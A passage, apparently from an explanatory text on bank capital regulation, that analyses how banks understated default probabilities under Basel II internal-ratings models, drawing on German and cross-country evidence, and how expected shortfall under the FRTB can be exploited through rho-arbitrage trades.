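The results match the risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61% in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the Basel II text. A bank that halves its estimate of this borrower's probability of default can therefore cut its required capital by €1.82 million, or about a quarter, without changing the loan.

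### Which estimates a bank gains most by lowering

The curve that links PD to the risk weight is concave, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. The next table, which takes its weights from the same annex, shows how much the risk weight falls when a bank halves its PD estimate at different points on the curve.

| PD lowered from | to | Risk weight before | Risk weight after | Share of capital saved | Fall in weight per 0.01 points of PD |
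|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0.05% | 29.65% | 19.65% | 34% | 2.00 points |
| 0.50% | 0.25% | 69.61% | 49.47% | 29% | 0.81 points |
| 1.00% | 0.50% | 92.32% | 69.61% | 25% | 0.45 points |
| 2.00% | 1.00% | 114.86% | 92.32% | 20% | 0.23 points |
| 10.00% | 5.00% | 193.09% | 149.86% | 22% | 0.09 points |

Cutting a loan's estimated PD by 0.01 percentage points saves more than 20 times as much capital when the PD is 0.10% as when it is 10%. But if a bank halves every estimate, it saves more capital per loan on its riskier borrowers, because those loans need more capital to begin with.

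Low estimates of the probability of default (PD) are the hardest to disprove. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans that default independently, and it reports half their true PD. If the true PD is 2%, the bank will have about 20 defaults a year when its model predicts 10. If the reported 1% were correct, 20 or more defaults would occur only about once in 300 years. If the true PD is 0.10%, the bank will have about one default a year when its model predicts 0.5. If the reported 0.05% were correct, at least one default would still occur in 39% of years, so a supervisor would learn almost nothing from seeing one.

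The concave curve also lets a bank save capital with estimates that are right on average. Two equal loans with true PDs of 1% and 2% have an average risk weight of 103.6%. If the bank reports 0.5% and 2.5%, the average PD is still 1.5%, but the average risk weight falls to 95.9%. A supervisor who compared predicted and actual defaults for the whole portfolio would find nothing wrong.

### The caution in the formula

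The 99.9% level was much stricter than the 99% level for trading risk, but it applied only to the state of the economy. The formula takes the PD as given and adds no margin for error in the bank's estimate. If a bank estimates a PD of 0.5% for one-year loans, where the maturity adjustment is 1, but the true PD is 1%, its capital and provisions will fail to cover the losses in about one year in 250, rather than the nominal one in 1,000.

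Basel II contained several other safeguards, which differed in how well they dealt with a PD that was too low.

The Committee reserved the right to multiply all model-based risk-weighted assets by a scaling factor. According to a text the BIS publishes, the aim was to keep total capital roughly steady while still rewarding banks that adopted the advanced methods. The European rules set the factor at 1.06. Like the multiplier on VaR, it doesn't change which estimates a bank would benefit from lowering.

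Basel II also set a minimum PD of 0.03% for companies, which gives a risk weight of 14.4% on the assumptions above. The current text on the BIS website sets the minimum at 0.05%, which would give 19.7% on the same assumptions. A minimum removes the reward for estimating any lower, but it has no effect when a bank assigns a PD of 0.2% to a company that should have one of 0.5%.

Temporary floors limited how far a bank's required capital could fall. According to the BIS, a bank on the foundation approach had to hold at least 95% of the capital required under the 1988 accord in the first year, and banks on either approach had to hold at least 90% in the second and 80% in the third. The floors applied however a bank had estimated its PDs, but they were designed to ease the transition and fell each year.

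Under the foundation approach, banks also had no choice over LGD. Under the advanced approach, they could lower their LGD estimates too, and because required capital is proportional to LGD, a 10% reduction cuts it by 10% at any PD.

### Germany's staggered introduction

The most detailed evidence on how banks used this formula comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, uses the central bank's credit register, which records every loan relationship of at least €1.5 million. Since 2008 the register has also recorded each bank's PD for the borrower.

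Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the internal ratings approach. These were the largest banks, with average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the others. To adopt the approach, a bank had to submit a plan dividing its loans into portfolios, then win approval for the models behind each portfolio. The supervisor wanted evidence that the bank had used a model internally for at least three years. The supervisor approved models one at a time, partly because it lacked the staff to examine them all at once. A bank typically had five years to move all its portfolios to the new approach. Once it had moved a portfolio, it could not move it back or pick out individual loans.

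This slow rollout makes it possible to compare PDs within the same bank. Between 2008 and 2012, a bank's PDs determined required capital for some of its portfolios but not others. The bank estimated PDs for both, since it needed a record to get the remaining models approved.

| Year | PD, standardised loans | Defaults, standardised loans | PD, internal ratings loans | Defaults, internal ratings loans |
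|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.65% | 2.57% | 1.53% | 3.05% |
| 2009 | 2.92% | 2.48% | 1.93% | 2.89% |
| 2010 | 2.64% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 2.30% |
| 2011 | 2.39% | 1.88% | 1.74% | 2.51% |
| 2012 | 2.37% | 1.93% | 1.60% | 2.13% |

Where PDs affected capital, the banks predicted too few defaults in every year, including the recovery years after 2009, but they predicted slightly too many where PDs had no effect on capital. An unexpected recession would have made both sets of estimates err in the same direction.

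Behn and colleagues nonetheless found that the approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not. A model can rank borrowers well and still be wrong about the level of risk, since halving every PD would not change the ranking.

### One firm, two estimates

The portfolios may have differed in ways not visible in the averages, so the main test uses only companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, with one loan under each regime. Under German loan contracts, a default on one loan usually counts as a default on all of the company's loans. Two banks lending to the same company were therefore estimating the chance of the same event.

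Banks' estimates of the probability of default for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower where those estimates determined capital requirements. The 22% figure comes from an analysis that also adjusts for each bank's general tendency to report high or low in a given year.

The effect on capital is smaller because the capital curve is concave. The median PD was 0.38%. If that was 22% too low, the correct PD was 0.49%, and €100 million of unsecured lending should have required €5.85 million of capital instead of €5.19 million. If it was 29% too low, the correct PD was 0.54% and the requirement €6.09 million. Correcting the PDs would therefore raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%, so the banks held roughly 11 to 15% less than the corrected requirement.

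Understating PD by this much weakens the formula's protection but leaves much of it in place. For a one-year loan, it raises the chance that losses exceed capital and provisions from one in 1,000 to about one in 500 or 600.

Behn and colleagues also looked at interest rates, which show how a bank treated a borrower when its own money was at stake. The register does not record rates, so they inferred them from repayment schedules and from the interest that firms reported paying. Rates on loans under the internal ratings approach averaged 8.8%, compared with 7.9% for other loans. For the same company in the same year, the gap was 1 to 2 percentage points. The banks charged these borrowers more than other lenders did, even though they reported to the supervisor that the borrowers were safer than other lenders thought.

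Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the real risk. The evidence is suggestive, but the same-company comparison rests on only 1,677 observations. Since both lenders faced the same default, a higher rate must also partly reflect something other than the chance of default. One loan may have been harder to recover or had a longer life. The rates do show that banks weren't passing on the benefit of an unusually optimistic view of the borrower.

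If the banks had kept the extra interest, it could in principle have made up for the missing capital, but they paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders over the period. The banks that stayed on the standardised approach retained all their earnings and also raised outside capital.

### Where the €34.7 billion comes from

Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if actual default rates had replaced the default probabilities the banks reported. The researchers divided the loans under the internal ratings-based approach into four equal groups by reported default probability.

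| Reported PD | Unsecured loans (€bn) | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital on reported PDs (€bn) | Capital on actual defaults (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | 580 | almost 10 | 10.8 | 35.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4% | 147 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.4 to 1.1% | 121 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 156 | 1.2 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| All | 1,003 | | 45.6 | 80.3 |

About 70% of the shortfall comes from the loans that the banks rated safest. Their average reported PD was 0.06%, but their actual default rate was 0.53%. The minimum PD would have done little to close this gap, because the reported average was already above the minimum. If 0.53% was the true long-run rate, capital and provisions on a one-year loan would run out about once in 23 years.

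Only part of this shortfall is evidence of gaming. If the same-company gap of 12.5 to 17.5% applied to the whole €45.6 billion, it would account for only €6 to 8 billion. This estimate is rough because a given understatement lowers required capital proportionally more on safe loans, but it leaves most of the €34.7 billion unexplained.

Part of the rest comes from how the groups were formed. Any estimate contains random error, and a group selected for its low estimates will include many that are low by accident. Even honest banks would therefore report PDs below actual defaults at the bottom of the table, but they would also report PDs above actual defaults at the top, which these banks did not. The calculation also applies the default rate per loan to each group's total volume, so its result is too high if larger loans defaulted less often. The years 2008 to 2012 also included a deep recession,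 though the standardised portfolios had no shortfall during it.

Differences between banks are better evidence of incentives. When banks using internal ratings lent to the same company in the same year, those with less capital reported lower PDs. A bank's reported PD was about 2% higher for each additional percentage point in its capital ratio, so a bank with a ratio of 10% would report a PD roughly 10% lower than a bank with a ratio of 15%. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower PDs than banks with large investment banking businesses, for which capital against loans mattered less. Both results resemble what Begley and colleagues found in trading. However, larger banks reported somewhat higher PDs than smaller ones, which does not fit the simple view that the most sophisticated banks exploit the rules most.

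### Why existing loans kept their PDs

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in PDs when lending relationships moved to the new approach. They were checking whether banks exploited it in the obvious way, by waiting until a portfolio was approved and then cutting the PDs in it. JPMorgan's new VaR model had similarly cut the measured risk of positions the bank already held. They used 7,685 observations of relationships that moved, and counted a relationship as having moved only after the bank had made a new loan to the company and reassessed it. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average cut of 22%.

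They did find that actual defaults exceeded reported PDs by more on internal ratings loans made in the 12 months after the reform than on those made in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points by 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Standardised loans show no such difference, which is evidence against the explanation that loans made in 2007 were simply worse because the crisis was close. The standardised estimates for 2009 are too imprecise to settle the matter, but those for 2010 exclude an effect of the same size.

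The bias therefore seems to have entered through new lending, and there are at least two ways that could happen.

A loan officer has some discretion in assessing a new borrower, because a model can include judgements about the quality of the company's management or its competitive position as well as its accounts. If a lower PD reduces the capital the bank must hold, the officer has less reason to record bad impressions. The supervisor has no earlier estimate from that bank for comparison, so it sees no sign that anything was left out. This would be gaming even if nobody had decided on it as a policy.

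Banks' estimates can also end up too low without any bias in anyone's judgement. Suppose three banks assess a company whose true PD is 0.5%, and their models give 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, which is right on average. Once capital depends on the PD, the bank with the 0.3% estimate needs the least capital for the loan and can make the best offer. If it wins, the credit register will contain only its estimate. Over many loans, this fills each bank's books with borrowers whose risk its model underestimates. Economists call this the winner's curse.

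The interest rates suggest that the winner's curse is not the whole explanation, because a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less than its rivals. But after the reform, the 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest, with the largest increases going to companies with low PDs. The Committee had wanted banks to lend more to safe companies, but those were also the companies whose risk the banks understated most.

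A supervisor who approves a model and then watches for changes in it will miss underestimated risk in new loans, because the model and existing borrowers' PDs stay the same while the mix of new borrowers and the judgements about them change. Testing has to compare predictions with defaults separately for loans made after approval. By the time enough of those loans have defaulted, the bank has had a lower capital requirement for years.

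### Other explanations for the German results

Banks may have moved some portfolios to internal ratings early because the models for those portfolios were optimistic. Banks wanted to move quickly, and portfolios with low estimated probabilities of default (PDs) offered the largest saving in capital. Behn and colleagues think the approval process made it hard for banks to choose the order this way, and the results that compare only loans under internal ratings do not depend on that order.

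Rigid rules are another possible cause. Staff could override a model's PD, but frequent overrides would draw the supervisor's attention, so a bank might have kept a figure it knew was out of date. However, loans under the advanced approach had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation approach. The advanced approach gives banks more discretion, so it should have done better if rigidity were the cause. Those averages suggest that discretion was the problem, though the detailed regressions were mostly too imprecise to confirm it.

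Higher interest rates might also have compensated banks for the risk of loans defaulting together, which a single loan's PD doesn't measure. If so, the internal ratings loans should have had unusually few defaults in good years and unusually many in bad years, but they had more defaults in both.

The supervisor may have known about the low estimates and tolerated them to encourage lending. Behn and colleagues doubt this, citing later statements by central bankers who wanted the problem fixed. They suggest that supervisors missed the problem because they had hundreds of models to check, examined them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates. If a model covered 200 of the safest companies and put their default rate at 0.06% when the true rate was 0.53%, there would still be no defaults in about a third of years.

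Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They also leave open whether the reform did more harm than good, since it tied capital more closely to each loan's risk and supported some additional lending. In the terms used for trading, most of what they found is optimisation within the rules, possibly mixed with honest error.

### Evidence from 21 countries

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) used less detailed data but covered more countries. It followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually won approval for the internal ratings approach. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, it fell from 51.5% to 48.6%, which raised the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% with no new capital.

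A fall in average risk weights can have innocent causes. The bank may have moved into safer assets, or the new models may have corrected a 100% weight that had always been too high for some loans. The models may also have underestimated risk by accident. Mariathasan and Merrouche could not observe motives, so they looked for results that would be hard to explain without manipulation.

- Risk weights fell mainly at banks with less capital.
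- They fell less in countries with stricter external audits, and more where one supervisor had many such banks to oversee.
- Among banks that later failed or needed rescuing, average risk weights rose before the failure if the bank had not yet adopted its own models, as one would expect. They did not rise at banks that had adopted them, and at the weakly capitalised ones they fell.

The audit result is the most useful of these for policy, because honest mistakes in a model should not depend much on whether the auditor has a legal duty to report misconduct. But countries with strict audits may differ in other ways, and there are only 21 of them.

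In much of the analysis, a bank counts as weakly capitalised if its capital ratio is below the sample average plus one standard deviation, which includes most banks. The finding also holds when the cutoff is the average itself. The explanation that banks moved into safer assets is harder to rule out. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for types of loan, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant, although the sample had shrunk to 148 observations and the effect remained at banks with less capital.

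Mariathasan and Merrouche used loans that had gone bad to test for accidental error in banks' models. If weakly capitalised banks simply had poor models, approval to use their own default estimates should have led them to make more bad loans. Instead, recorded bad loans rose at the better capitalised banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche concede that weak banks may have been slower to admit that a loan had gone bad, in which case the test is little evidence about their models. Their conclusion that manipulation explains part of the fall in risk weights is modest and fits their evidence.

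In their data, the choice between the foundation and advanced approaches made no difference, unlike in the German averages. The test was weak because few of the banks applied the advanced approach to much of their lending.

### What differences between banks can prove

By the early 2010s, several official bodies and analysts had noticed that banks' risk weights differed more than their businesses seemed to justify. Mariathasan and Merrouche summarise the early work. The British regulator asked banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio and received a wide range of capital requirements. Barclays analysts found that a single bank's risk-weighted assets for loans in the same risk category could change by up to 20% in a year. In 2013, a Basel Committee comparison found that modelling choices were an important source of differences in trading-risk weights, and the European Banking Authority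 concluded that banks' weights reflected both real differences and other factors.

Real differences between banks should be a large part of any explanation of why their risk weights differ. A bank that lends against houses at half their value should have lower risk weights than one that lends unsecured to small firms. Accounting rules and national regulation also vary. Comparing average weights can't separate these factors from gaming, but the shared-portfolio exercise can, because every bank assesses the same loans.

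Disagreement about the same company does not prove that banks are acting strategically. Three honest banks might put a company's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and their risk weights would differ widely. If they all shaded their estimates to 0.3%, the differences would vanish but the problem would be worse. Evidence of strategy has to show that the estimates err in one direction, and err further where a bank gains more from it. The German same-company tests meet that standard. Behn and colleagues say that three other studies confirm their findings in different settings: Begley and colleagues on trading risk, Berg and Koziol (2017) on the consistency of banks' ratings, and Plosser and Santos (2014), for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, on banks' incentives and the quality of their risk models.

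### Supervisors check the models again

In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed the assets of 25 German banks, which held most of the loans in Behn and colleagues' sample. The banks had to add about €3 billion to their provisions for losses on company loans, or 0.5% of those loans. Banks with a larger share of internal ratings loans tended to need larger additions, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation is modest and the sample is small, but the additions came from an examination of the loans themselves and don't depend on anyone's estimates of default probability.

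In 2017 the European Central Bank began a wider review of internal models, with more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. That year the Basel Committee agreed to raise the minimum probability of default, narrow the choice of estimation methods and add a floor on total model-based requirements.

Better supervision should help if the problem is careless or skewed modelling, and Mariathasan and Merrouche's results on audits support that view. Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would go away even if supervisors built the models themselves, because banks would adapt to whatever model was in force. With a supervisor's model, loan officers could no longer leave out a bad impression of a company. But the model would overrate some companies, as every model does, and a bank could still save capital by finding those companies and lending to them.

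## 2009 to 2026: replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall

The losses of 2007 and 2008 showed the danger of basing VaR on calm years and of ignoring how large the losses beyond its cutoff could be. In 2009 the Basel Committee changed which data banks had to use, but it kept VaR itself until its trading-book rules of 2016, which it revised in 2019.

### Stressed VaR and the default charge

The 2009 rules required each bank to calculate stressed VaR as well as ordinary VaR. For stressed VaR, the bank runs its model on its current positions but uses price movements from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2008, instead of recent ones. It multiplies each VaR figure by at least 3 and adds the two resulting charges. The desk in the earlier example, with a steady ten-day VaR of $31.6 million, needed about $95 million of capital under the old rules. If prices moved twice as much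 in the stress period, its stressed VaR is $63.2 million and its required capital rises to about $285 million.

Stressed VaR removes much of the delay that O'Brien and Szerszen blamed for the exceptions of 2007, because its data always include a bad year. It also reduces the benefit of choosing a short, calm sample for ordinary VaR. In this example, a bank that halves its ordinary VaR this way now cuts its total charge by a sixth instead of by half. But stressed VaR is still a 99% quantile, so a bank could still hide losses beyond it, and it covers only the risks that materialized in the chosen year.

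The 2009 rules also added a charge for losses from defaults and downgrades, which banks had to estimate over a full year at the 99.9% level. A ten-day VaR captures little default risk, because few issuers default in any ten days. In Avellaneda's bond example with a default chance of 0.9%, 100 units of a single bond showed no loss at the 99% level. At 99.9% the loss is $10,000, compared with $310 for the portfolio of 100 different bonds, so the measure correctly ranks the single bond as riskier. A bond with a default chance of 0.05% would still show no loss at 99.9%.

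The Committee itself set the capital charges for most securitised assets, the kind on which UBS had lost so much, instead of relying on banks' models. A companion measure for portfolios of credit derivatives produced the $6.3 billion estimate that JPMorgan's risk officer dismissed in 2012.

### Expected shortfall at 97.5%

By 2013 the Committee had proposed replacing 99% VaR as the basis for capital with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. According to *Model risk of risk models*, the crisis had made the existing models look unreliable, especially in how they handled extreme losses and how open they were to manipulation. The finished rules are known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, or FRTB.

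If a desk's results are normally distributed, expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33. If the results have fat tails, expected shortfall exceeds VaR by more, about 11% for a tail index of 3. The Committee also cut the minimum multiplier from 3 to 1.5, though other parts of the new rules raise the capital requirement.

One of these is the choice of data. Expected shortfall has to reflect the worst twelve months since 2007 for the bank's current positions. Many prices that a bank models today have no record going back that far, so it starts with a reduced set of prices that do. If R is the expected shortfall from the reduced set in the stress period, r the figure from the reduced set with recent data, and f the figure from all prices with recent data, the bank uses

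R × max(1, f / r).

If R is $40 million, r is $16 million and f is $20 million, the result is $50 million. The ratio is valid only if the missing prices add the same proportion of risk in a crisis as they do now. This is doubtful for new products, which may not have been through a crisis yet.

### Illiquid assets, scarce prices and tests of each desk

The FRTB replaces the single 10-day period of 1996 with periods of 10 to 120 days for selling or hedging a position. The period is 10 days for the shares of large companies and 60 days for the credit spreads of risky corporate bonds. Under the square-root rule, an expected shortfall of $10 million over 10 days becomes $24.5 million over 60 days.

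Some assets trade too rarely for a model of their prices to be reliable. A bank may therefore model a price only if it can show at least 100 real trades or firm quotes in a year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four. For other prices, the bank has to calculate a separate charge from a stress scenario, so that missing data no longer make a position look safe.

Supervisors also approve models one trading desk at a time. A desk must use the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year against its 99% VaR, or more than 30 against its 97.5% VaR. These limits are loose, since an accurate model would average 2.5 and 6.25 exceptions a year. If its results are normally distributed, a desk that reports 70% of its true VaR has only about an even chance of exceeding 12.

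Expected shortfall sets the capital, but supervisors still test VaR because its exceptions, the days when losses exceed it, are easy to count. Testing expected shortfall means judging the average size of a few large losses. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) summarises a long dispute over how reliably this can be done.

The most original test is the profit and loss attribution test. For each of the last 250 days, the bank calculates the desk's profit on unchanged positions twice, once with the traders' full pricing systems and once with the risk model. The desk fails if the rank correlation between the two series is below 0.70 or if their cumulative distributions differ by more than 0.12 at any point.

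This test could have caught JPMorgan's spreadsheet error. If a model halves every price change, its days keep the same order from best to worst, so the rank correlation stays perfect. But its profits are spread half as widely, which leaves a gap of about 0.16 between the two distributions if both are normal. The test would not have caught UBS's hedged mortgage tranches, because on ordinary days the model and the traders' systems would both have shown almost no change.

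### The option trade under both measures

The earlier desk that bought one put and sold two cut its VaR while deepening its loss in a crash. Expected shortfall at 97.5% has to average the crash, which has a probability of 0.8%, with enough of the slump to make up 2.5%. Before the trade it is

(0.8 × 30 + 1.7 × 10) / 2.5 = 16.4.

The same calculation with losses of 46 and 6 gives 18.8. The capital figures below use the minimum multipliers and leave out the other charges. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

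| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a crash | 30 | 46 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 6 |
| Capital at 3 × VaR | 30 | 18 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 16.4 | 18.8 |
| Capital at 1.5 × expected shortfall | 24.6 | 28.2 |

Expected shortfall rises when a bank makes the trade, as Daníelsson had expected, so the trade no longer saves capital. But required capital rises by only $3.6 million when the loss in a crash rises by $16 million. The increase is smaller for rarer crashes. An extra dollar of loss adds 32 cents to expected shortfall if the event has a probability of 0.8%, but only 4 cents if the probability is 0.1%, and a bank can offset 4 cents with a small gain elsewhere.

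### The worst expected loss over a set of distributions

Expected shortfall belongs to a class that Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999, the coherent risk measures. Unlike VaR, these are subadditive, so combining positions never increases their total measured risk. They also meet three requirements that VaR meets too:

- A position that does at least as well as another in every outcome has no more risk.
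- Adding a dollar of cash reduces risk by a dollar.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is a worst case over a set of probability distributions. If X is the profit on a position and E_Q(−X) its expected loss under the distribution Q, then

risk of X = the largest E_Q(−X) for any Q in the set.

For 97.5% expected shortfall, the set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 40 times its probability in the bank's model, since 1/0.025 is 40. In the option example, the most pessimistic distribution raises the probability of a crash from 0.8% to 32% and assigns the remaining 68% to the slump. The expected loss before the trade is again 0.32 × 30 + 0.68 × 10 = 16.4.

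Expected shortfall assesses each position as if its worst outcomes were up to 40 times as likely as the bank believes. This seems very cautious, but a bank can still find positions that look safe under all the distributions the measure considers.

Suppose a bank insures a client against a rare crash. It collects a premium of $1 million and pays out $21 million if the crash happens, so it either gains $1 million or loses $20 million. Its model gives the crash a probability of 0.1%, so no distribution in the set goes above 4%. Even at 4%, the bank expects to make

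0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 20 = $0.16 million.

The expected shortfall is therefore −$0.16 million. The position counts as reducing the bank's risk, and the apparent benefit grows as the bank sells more copies.

| Copies | Usual gain ($m) | Loss in a crash ($m) | Lowest expected profit in the set ($m) | Expected shortfall ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
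| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 16 | −16 |

Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call such a position a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. It costs nothing to enter, has a measured risk of zero or less, and might make money. Unlike a true arbitrage, it might also lose money.

They show why no limit on a coherent measure can stop a bank from building up such a position. If Y is the bank's existing book and λ is the number of copies of X, then

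ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The first step uses subadditivity and the requirement that risk grows in proportion to size. The second step holds because ρ(X) is zero or less. Subadditivity, which VaR lacks, therefore helps guarantee that the bank can add the crash insurance to any book without raising its measured risk.

### Whether markets offer such trades

The example needs a very high premium. The client pays 4.8 cents per dollar of cover against an event with a 0.1% probability in the bank's model, which is about 48 times the expected payout. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a complete market, where traders can buy or sell a payoff on any outcome, a ρ-arbitrage against expected shortfall exists only if a dollar of cover against some event costs at least 1/p times the event's probability in the model. Here p is the share of cases that the measure averages. Basel sets it at 2.5%,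 so the threshold is 40 times the probability.

In the Black–Scholes model, the standard theory of option prices, this ratio rises without limit as falls become more extreme, so an arbitrage exists at every level. The danger is less practical than the theorem makes it sound. If shares earn 0.4 standard deviations a year more than safe bonds, the event used in a one-year trade must be a fall of more than nine standard deviations, and nobody quotes a price for that. Armstrong and Brigo themselves find the returns needed for an arbitrage unrealistic when asset returns are normally distributed and there are no options.

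Their test on real prices is more worrying. They took the bid and ask prices of S&P 500 index options expiring in March 2014, on each trading day of one week that February, and searched for the smallest p at which an arbitrage existed. With a GARCH model of the index, the smallest p was never above 0.39%. With a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the option prices, it was always below 0.01%. An arbitrage at one p is also an arbitrage at any larger p, including the 2.5% that corresponds to a 97.5% expected shortfall limit. On all five days, therefore, the options market contained positions that such a limit would have let a bank hold in any quantity.

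One week is a small sample, and two runs of the GARCH simulation on the same day's prices could give quite different results. Armstrong and Brigo also stress that the result depends heavily on the probability model. The calculation assumes that a trader can buy or sell any amount without moving the price, which JPMorgan's traders found to be untrue.

The problem matters even though it depends on the bank's model. When the market price for an event is 48 times the value from a bank's model, the most likely explanation is that the model is wrong. Suppose the client is paying twice the expected payout, so the true probability of a crash is about 2.4%. The correct expected shortfall is then $19 million a copy, but the bank reports −$0.16 million. A bank that maximizes profit per unit of measured risk will end up favoring trades where its model makes this kind of error, which is a version of the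 winner's curse in lending.

A bank can get around a stricter level by choosing a rarer event. At 98%, the set allows probabilities up to 50 times those in the model, so the crash can reach 5% and the position shows a small positive risk. The bank can instead sell insurance against an event that its model puts at 0.05%. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (Herdegen and Khan, 2020) proves that such arbitrage cannot be ruled out in general unless the measure is as conservative as the worst case. Under that measure, a bank would need capital for the largest possible loss on every position, including the full value of every unsecured loan, so it could hardly lend.

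### Traders who do not bear the losses

A cautious owner might refuse large amounts of the crash insurance even if the rule allowed them, but a trader has less reason to refuse. Armstrong and Brigo assume a trader whose liability is limited, as shareholders' is. The trader shares in the gains but can lose no more than a job and a reputation, however large the bank's loss. With 1% of the gains and none of the losses, the trader would expect to earn about $10,000 from one copy of the insurance and about $1 million from 100.

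Armstrong and Brigo (2017) find that in many standard market models, an expected shortfall limit does not restrain such a trader, who can reach the same highest expected benefit with or without it. Like the crash insurance, the best strategy yields a moderate gain almost always and an enormous loss in a tiny share of cases. As that share shrinks towards zero, the loss grows without bound but hardly affects the trader.

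Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting expected harm, where harm rises faster than the loss. For example, harm could be the square of the loss in millions of dollars. Expected harm is then 0.001 × 20², or 0.4, for one copy of the insurance and 0.001 × 2,000², or 4,000, for 100 copies. A hundredfold increase in size therefore uses up ten thousand times as much of the limit. They prove that such limits work in a market with finitely many assets and no true arbitrage. If the model's probability is 24 times too low, the limit is 24 times too loose, but it still caps the size of the position.

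The drawback is that a large bank faces a stricter limit in proportion to its size than a small one. Artzner and colleagues had defended subadditivity partly because without it a bank could lower its required capital by splitting into separate companies. A hundred affiliates with one copy each would have a combined score of 40 instead of 4,000. Armstrong and Brigo answer that large institutions ought to face stricter limits. That is reasonable, but to stop the splitting, supervisors would still have to treat the affiliates as one group.

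*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) partly defends the existing measures. Armstrong and Brigo's results apply to a limit that the trader meets once, at the start. If the limit applies continuously, VaR and expected shortfall restrain the trader more effectively, because the trader has to cut the position as a loss becomes more likely. Banks recalculate their risk daily, which is closer to a continuous limit. The defence is weakest for a sudden crash, which leaves no time to cut the position.

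### Defaults that expected shortfall misses

Expected shortfall also averages gains with losses inside the worst 2.5% of cases, so a surplus in a milder slump can offset losses in a crash. This matters if a regulator uses the measure to judge whether a whole bank is solvent, because creditors can't collect that surplus in the crash. *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall* (Koch-Medina and Munari, 2016) shows that the measure can misrepresent extreme losses, need not protect creditors much better than VaR does, and may leave room for regulatory arbitrage.

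One hypothetical bank is $2 million short of what it owes in half of its worst 2.5% of cases and has $2 million to spare in the other half. A second bank has $10 million to spare in almost all of its worst 2.5% of cases, but is $240 million short in 0.1% of all cases. Both average zero over the worst 2.5%, so both pass a test that requires expected shortfall to be no more than zero. The expected loss to creditors is $25,000 at the first bank and $240,000 at the second.

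The bank exploits the same averaging with the crash insurance. The insurance's loss contributes $0.8 million to expected shortfall, and the $1 million gains in the remaining 2.4% of cases contribute −$0.96 million. If the measure ignored the gains, each copy would add $0.8 million of risk and the bank would reach its limit.

### How well anyone can estimate it

These calculations all assume the probabilities are known, but a bank has to estimate them from limited data. A year of 250 trading days contains about six days in the worst 2.5%. Suppose the six largest losses were 10, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5, in millions of dollars. Their average, which estimates expected shortfall, is 7, and the 99% VaR, the third-largest loss, is also 7. If the worst day had cost 22 instead of 10, the average would be 9 and the VaR would still be 7. Because expected shortfall depends on the most extreme days, it captures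 hidden losses, but a single day can also change it a lot.

Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, found that forecasts of VaR and expected shortfall from small samples are extremely uncertain, and that VaR is the more precise of the two. They drew artificial returns from fat-tailed distributions, estimated both measures from each sample and repeated this ten million times (appendix). VaR was also more precise when they compared the measures at the levels in the Basel rules, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How Well Do You Measure Risk?*. The estimates would need about half a century of daily data to behave as expected in theory, according to Macrosynergy's summary of the 2016 version, *The risks in statistical risk measures*.

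Daníelsson and Zhou also preferred scaling up one-day estimates by the square-root rule to the Committee's 2013 proposal of measuring overlapping ten-day periods. Daníelsson had attacked scaling in 2001, so this preference is more a criticism of overlapping periods than praise for the square-root rule.

Danielsson and Zhou nonetheless thought expected shortfall had the advantage of being harder to manipulate. In a later version, they wrote that a bank can easily under-report VaR on purpose without breaking any rule. Their World Economic Forum column, *Why is risk so hard to measure?* (2015), adds that a bank is more likely to manipulate risk through its choice of trades than through its choice of method, since a method that gives a low figure today may not do so tomorrow. This holds for small differences between methods, but it fits less well with the large effect that Mariathasan and colleagues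 found for the length of the data sample.

The column's example of a manipulative trade is an investment in assets whose risk everyone underestimates, such as structured credit. Expected shortfall offers little protection against this trade. An event with a daily probability of 0.1% is missing from 78% of one-year samples, and a bank that relies on one of those samples will treat the event as impossible whether it uses value-at-risk or expected shortfall. Using data from a stress period helps only if a similar event happened in that period.

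### Who will use the new models, and when

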